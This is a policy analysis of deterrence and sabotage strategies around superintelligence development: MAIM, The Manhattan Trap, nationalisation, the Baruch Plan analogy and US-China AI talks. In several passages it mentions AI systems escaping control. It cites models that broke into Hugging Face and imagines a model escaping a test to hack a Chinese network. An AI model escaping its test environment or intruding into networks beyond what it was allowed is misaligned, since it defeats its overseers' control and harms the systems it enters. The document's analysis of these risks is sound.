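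The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would start by spying on its rival's labs. If what it found alarmed it, its hackers could spoil training runs, and its agents could later damage power lines or other equipment. Missile strikes on data centres would come last. Each step is meant to warn the rival that worse will follow if it continues.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers, should provoke sabotage. They also want governments to discuss their red lines, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their data centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

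MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to strike back if attacked. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to attack before its rival has done any harm. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the Cold War arrangement, in which peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

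Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work by multiplying three probabilities:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China's sabotage will delay American development by at least six months.
- If both happen, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

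The result is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that someone can find the strategic logic strong and still expect the threat to fail.

### Where the threat could fail

The most common objection is that nobody would know when to attack. Mazarr, of RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. Delaney adds that a country could enlarge its computing capacity and training runs gradually, so that no single increase seemed to justify a response. The start of recursion would also be hard to identify, because labs already use AI in much of their research and somebody would have to decide when that research had become fully autonomous.

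MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises the possibility that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They also think vague red lines can deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. But a lab could start recursive self-improvement without outsiders knowing, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

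Analysts also disagree about targets. Mazarr and two colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Both claims could be right, because destroying a country's AI industry might take hundreds of strikes, while delaying its most advanced training run might take only a few.

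Poor visibility is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing each other's progress, which is more difficult than MAIM's supporters admit. A government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes mistakes far more harmful.

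One way to improve visibility is to leave labs less secure. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch a project and disrupt it by hacking it instead of firing missiles. This conflicts with one of the main reasons for nationalising AI, which is to stop foreign governments from stealing models.

Mazarr and his colleagues also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja think gradual escalation would prevent this, because a government could show alarm through a small cyberattack before doing anything worse. They also say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. These two replies are hard to reconcile, because an anonymous attack can ruin a training run, but the victim won't take it as a warning from Beijing unless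 it knows Beijing was responsible.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence gathering, keep up with each other's progress, and make their data centres hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. MAIM's supporters would see some of this protection as a provocation. If progress is gradual, Mazarr's plan is better because neither side needs a quick way to stop the other. If AI suddenly started improving itself, well-protected data centres might leave a frightened rival with only the most violent options.

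Mazarr saw little sign in early 2026 that either the American or the Chinese government was thinking about preventive attacks. American officials assumed they were ahead, and Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which applications mattered as much as having the best model. The November essay in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion suggests that Chinese thinking may be changing.

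### When sabotage would pay

A simple condition shows how nationalisation could affect a rival's decision. As an illustration, suppose the rival attacks if:

s × q × D > C

Here *s* is the chance that the attack works, *q* the chance that the project would otherwise bring dominance, *D* the rival's loss from being dominated, and *C* its expected loss from retaliation. The numbers below are invented and represent what the rival's leaders believe, which may be wrong.

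| Case | s | q | D | s × q × D | C | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 8 | No |
| State project that looks like a bid for dominance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| State project that looks less threatening | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Threatening project on dispersed, protected sites | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 9 | 12 | No |

In the second case, state ownership makes retaliation more damaging to the rival because an attack would hit government property. The attack still becomes worthwhile because the rival now thinks dominance is three times as likely. With *s* at 0.5 and *D* at 100, attacking private labs is worthwhile if *q* is above 0.16, and attacking the state project is worthwhile if *q* is above 0.24. In this example, nationalisation therefore deters an attack unless it also makes the project look much more likely to succeed.

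The extra deterrence may be small. A missile that hit a private data centre in Texas would kill Americans on American soil, and the United States would probably retaliate whoever owned the building. If *C* stayed at 8, attacking even the less threatening state project would leave the attacker better off.

A national project could also be more exposed to a single military attack, because the extreme security it needs would probably concentrate it in fewer places, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap*. If this raised *s* from 0.5 to 0.7 in the third case, the left side would rise from 10 to 14 and the rival would attack. Disconnecting the computers from the internet would make cyberattacks less likely to succeed, so a secure site might push a rival from hacking towards bombing.

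The condition overstates the appeal of attacks that only delay a project. If a successful strike cut the chance of dominance from 0.3 to 0.2 instead of to zero, the rival would gain 0.5 × 0.1 × 100, or 5, which is well below the cost of 12. A strike can even increase the danger. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear programme.

By contrast, a low-risk attack could be worthwhile even against private labs. If a covert cyberattack had only a 20% chance of working but an expected loss to the attacker of 1, its expected gain would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2. A rival may therefore try sabotage long before it considers war, whoever owns the labs. The danger is that the victim retaliates and each side then feels it has to escalate.

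American politicians could raise *q* without any technical progress. If a president persuaded Congress to fund a national project by promising that it would win the AI race, Chinese leaders would hear the promise too.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes two assumptions behind calls for an American race to superintelligence should be afraid of racing, though they do not argue that either assumption is true. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

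The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop the United States from building it. The United States could avoid this only under one of three conditions:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
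- The United States hides its progress. That is unlikely, because China could watch the project's electricity use, buildings, suppliers and researchers.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. That requires a very close race, which leaves no time for safety work.

China has more reason to use force if it cannot steal the research, but successful theft would shrink the American lead.

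The assumptions also imply a greater danger of losing control. An AI that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its own country if it escaped. It would also have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of rival AI systems, so researchers would have little time to develop ways of controlling it. Whoever controlled such an AI could use it against Americans as well as foreigners. A government in a race would develop it quickly and in secret, leaving the public little chance to object.

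A country has to avoid all three dangers to win. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding all three.

On this argument, a longer lead could make an accident less likely but a war more likely. The lead is meant to allow time for safety work, but it would also destroy China's hope of winning, and that hope may be what keeps China from attacking.

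Both assumptions are open to question. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, states have less reason to race or attack. *The Manhattan Trap* only covers what follows if the advantage is decisive, so Fearon's view does not refute it. But a government can avoid much of the trap by giving its national project a more limited aim, such as protecting power grids from hackers.

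The assumption about awareness is weaker than it looks, because governments can be partly convinced that superintelligence would be decisive. Chinese leaders who saw a small chance of this might well pay for a crash programme without considering an attack on a nuclear power, which could kill millions of people. Katzke and Futerman leave out governments that are partly convinced, though most probably are. Their evidence that countries would fight includes a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in a game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about real leaders.

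Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. They give these illustrative scores:

| What the two countries do | Score |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each |
| Both race | 1 each |
| Only one races | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

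If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, a country scores 10*p* on average by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, so very little trust is needed. But the answer depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that reward were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% sure of the other, and if it were 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough. A president who felt confident of controlling superintelligence and doubted that China would attack might think winning was worth that much.

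Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how fear can also favour racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Each government would still need good evidence that the other was complying.

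### How a national programme could help peace

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check an agreement because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and stay separate from the economy. Today's labs hardly fit that description, since they sell their frontier models to the public and run them in ordinary commercial data centres, but a national project could. If the United States and China each moved all frontier training into its own national programme, inspectors could treat any large training run outside those programmes as a violation.

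A national programme could also make it easier for a president to keep a promise to pause AI development. To carry out an agreed pause today, the president would need several competing companies to cooperate, and American law gives officials no clear power to stop a training run. The head of a state project could order the pause directly. But Congress could achieve much the same result by passing a law, as governments have done for other private industries. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year, many of them privately owned. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gates of a private company's rocket factory in Utah for 13 years.

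State ownership would make it clearer who was responsible for an accident. Under international law, a state answers for its own agencies but generally not for a private company unless it directed or controlled what the company did. If a state-owned American model broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would know whom to blame but would also have more reason to treat the accident as an attack. If the model belonged to a private company, Washington could apologise and punish the company. Clear responsibility would help settle the dispute afterwards but could make the first few hours more dangerous.

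A single programme might have fewer sites to inspect, although the government running it might be less willing to open them. A government that hid a military project from its own citizens would probably not want Chinese engineers inspecting it. State ownership can also help a government cheat on an agreement. The Soviet Union ran its illegal biological weapons programme in state institutes, where no shareholder or independent journalist could expose it.

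### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American and Soviet governments owned or controlled their entire nuclear programmes, yet they did not reach an agreement on nuclear weapons. This suggests that having few parties is not enough to secure one.

In March 1946, a group of American advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. They thought inspection of national plants would fail because a peaceful plant and a military one could look much alike. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, any national one would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess at its purpose.

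President Harry Truman gave the proposal to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules should always be punished, and that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before the control system was in place. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

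Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet one, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition stopped it from going further.

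The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. By then their arsenals were roughly comparable, and satellites let each side count the other's missile silos. This suggests that equality and good verification matter more for reaching an agreement than who owns the technology. If an American AI project had a large lead, the situation would be more like 1946, when Stalin was already working on his own bomb and had little reason to accept an agreement that left him behind.

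Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show what is running inside. An AI agreement would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment much earlier than the missile agreements did.

### Ways to show restraint

Patell and Guest look for ways to convince rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the illustration above, such reassurance would reduce *D*, the loss a rival expects from domination. If *D* fell from 100 to 70 in the case where attacking was worthwhile, the left side would fall from 15 to 10.5, and the rival would no longer attack.

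Spending money to look peaceful would not work, because a country that secretly planned to dominate would gain even more from calming its rivals and would willingly spend as much. A public promise has some value if breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a country that dominated the world might not care much about that.

A deposit is more promising, because a country loses it only by breaking its promise. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be enormous, because AI might make the United States so rich that losing the chips would hardly matter. The United States could also try to take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

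Patell and Guest suggest several other measures:

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | One person could not decide alone | One past bill covered only combat expected to last over a week, so a quick AI attack might not count |
| Tell more members of Congress about secret AI weapons | More people could object | It could reveal that such weapons are coming |
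| Train models to respect other countries' sovereignty | The models would refuse to help with an attack | Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training |
| Build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | They could not start a war | Engineers would have to define aggression in terms a machine can detect |

A national project would make some of these measures easier, since a single rule could cover every American frontier model. It would also put all the models under the control of the government that rivals distrust.

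Technical promises are especially hard to check. A rival would have to confirm that the models it knew about could not, or would not, help with an attack, and that there were no secret models, which might mean tracking large numbers of chips across the United States. Patell and Guest think the technology for checking known models is still immature, and American officials would not want to reveal how their best models work. Patell and Guest consider no single measure sufficient but think several together might be enough to prevent a war.

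### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle is useful, but neither side set up a way to check compliance.

The US and China resumed talks on AI under Trump as part of trade negotiations. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A dispute over tariffs could therefore interrupt the discussion of AI risks.

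Xi then made a state visit to Washington. According to China's account, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control': Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump*). At the end of the visit, both governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Their statements give the dialogue different names but the same purpose, an exchange of views on risks and benefits (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments have not begun negotiating a limit on superintelligence.

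The incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, a quick call might persuade Chinese officials that it was an accident. But the quoted statements do not define what counts as an incident or commit either side to answer within a set time. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

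The next round of the dialogue was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, but neither government seems to have published an account of a separate AI round.
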